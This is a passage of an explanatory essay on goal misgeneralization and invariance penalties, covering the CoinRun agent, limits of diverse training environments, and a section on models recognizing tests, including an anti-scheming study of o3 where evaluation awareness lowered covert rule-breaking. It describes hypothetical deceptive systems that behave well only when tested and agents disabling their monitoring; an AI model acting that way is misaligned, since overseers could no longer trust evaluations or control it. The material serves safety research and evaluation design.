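Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help an agent find the true cause of its reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that designers can often generate a wide range of situations in simulators, and that more capable systems should be better at finding the rare ones where an agent fails. The CoinRun result supports this view when the proxy is known, since a small amount of deliberate variation was enough.

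*Goal Misgeneralization* points out that it is difficult to anticipate every kind of diversity that matters. For example, a designer might think to move the yellow line but not to change its color. Some informative situations are also dangerous to create. To learn whether an agent would disable its own monitoring, a developer would have to give it a real chance to do so, or simulate one and hope the agent doesn't notice that it's a simulation.

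The case for invariance is therefore strongest when designers suspect a particular proxy and can change it while keeping the intended goal fixed. However, ordinary training on data that breaks the correlation between the proxy and the goal may then be enough, without a penalty. A penalty can help more when the correlation varies in strength and never breaks, but that is also when the theorems about too few environments and cancelling errors apply.

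### When a model recognizes a test

A system that can distinguish training and testing from other situations could behave well only during training and testing. Every training environment would share the feature "this is training", so the invariance constraint would never compare environments with and without it. *Goal Misgeneralization* discusses a hypothetical deceptive system that behaves in training exactly as a system with the intended goal would.

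Models already recognize some tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and experiments indicated that this awareness lowers that rate. The researchers couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

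If a hypothetical model recognizes 90% of tests and misbehaves in half of the situations it believes are real, tests will show misbehavior 5% of the time. After release, the rate could be as high as 50%.

Such a model only partly resembles the switching predictor from the nonlinear theorem. That predictor switches based on distance from the training examples, whereas a language model can recognize a test from meaningful clues it may have learned about from its training text, such as an implausible scenario. The model can also mistake a test for a real situation, or a real situation for a test, and the second mistake may lead it to behave well after release. Its recognition of tests is easier to study because researchers can change the clues and observe the effect. The o3 experiment didn't use an invariance penalty, so it doesn't show that such a penalty would teach a model to recognize tests.

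### What a developer can infer from a low penalty

A low IRMv1 penalty shows only that rescaling the output would hardly help in training, not which features the model uses. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) gives a theorem for highly similar training environments, in which a model that relies on spurious features can have a small penalty in training and a large one in the test environments. Different explanations for a low penalty call for different checks:

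| Possible explanation | Informative check |
|---|---|
| The model memorized the training data | Measure the penalty on new examples from the same environments |
| Errors cancel in the gradient | Test whether a more flexible classifier would lower the loss |
| A proxy never varied | Change the proxy while keeping the intended goal fixed |
| The model recognizes tests | Add or remove clues that suggest a test, and compare its behavior |

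If a developer tests a system on 300 situations sampled at random from those it will face and sees no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. This calculation doesn't apply if the real situations differ from the sampled ones or if the system behaves differently because it recognizes the test.

Inspecting a model's internal features can provide evidence that behavior alone doesn't, but the developer has to inspect the part that controls behavior. The CoinRun agent had an *actor* that chose its moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference, but the end of the level raised the estimate, which was highest when the agent touched the end wall. A developer who looked only at the critic might have concluded that the agent's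 goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.
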